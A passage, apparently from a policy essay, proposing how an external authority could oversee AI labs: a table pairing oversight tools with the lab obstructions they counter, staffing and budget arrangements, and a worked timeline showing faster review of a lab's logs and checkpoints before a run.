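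| Random samples from complete lists | Volume, selective delivery | The 100 random messages that exposed the gap in OpenAI's transcripts | Very rare events |
| Unescorted contact with staff | Gatekeeping | Boeing unit members' right to contact the FAA | Fear, or a witness who does not see that a fact matters |
| Public log of requests | Delay | Inspectors general's duty to tell Congress of significant delays | A lab that doesn't mind the publicity |

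The inspectors at Davis-Besse saw the deposits but did not understand them, and these arrangements would not have helped. The authority would also need one person whose job is to collect odd observations, including ones that seem trivial, and show them every week to specialists outside the building. The authority's staff would serve limited, overlapping terms so that newcomers can learn from people who know the lab. The member governments would fix its budget for several years and pay it directly.

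Under the new terms, the authority in the original example could have read the logs on day 3, including those filed as "containment checks", instead of waiting for the lab to find and review them. The early checkpoints would still have been in the archive until day 10, and the two checkpoints deleted in the routine clean-up would still have been lost. But the new terms would have removed the eight-day review and the five-day wait for the harness, so two weeks of analysis would have ended on day 24, six days before the run could start. If the lab had taken longer over the archive, a rule that stops the approval clock would have protected those six days.
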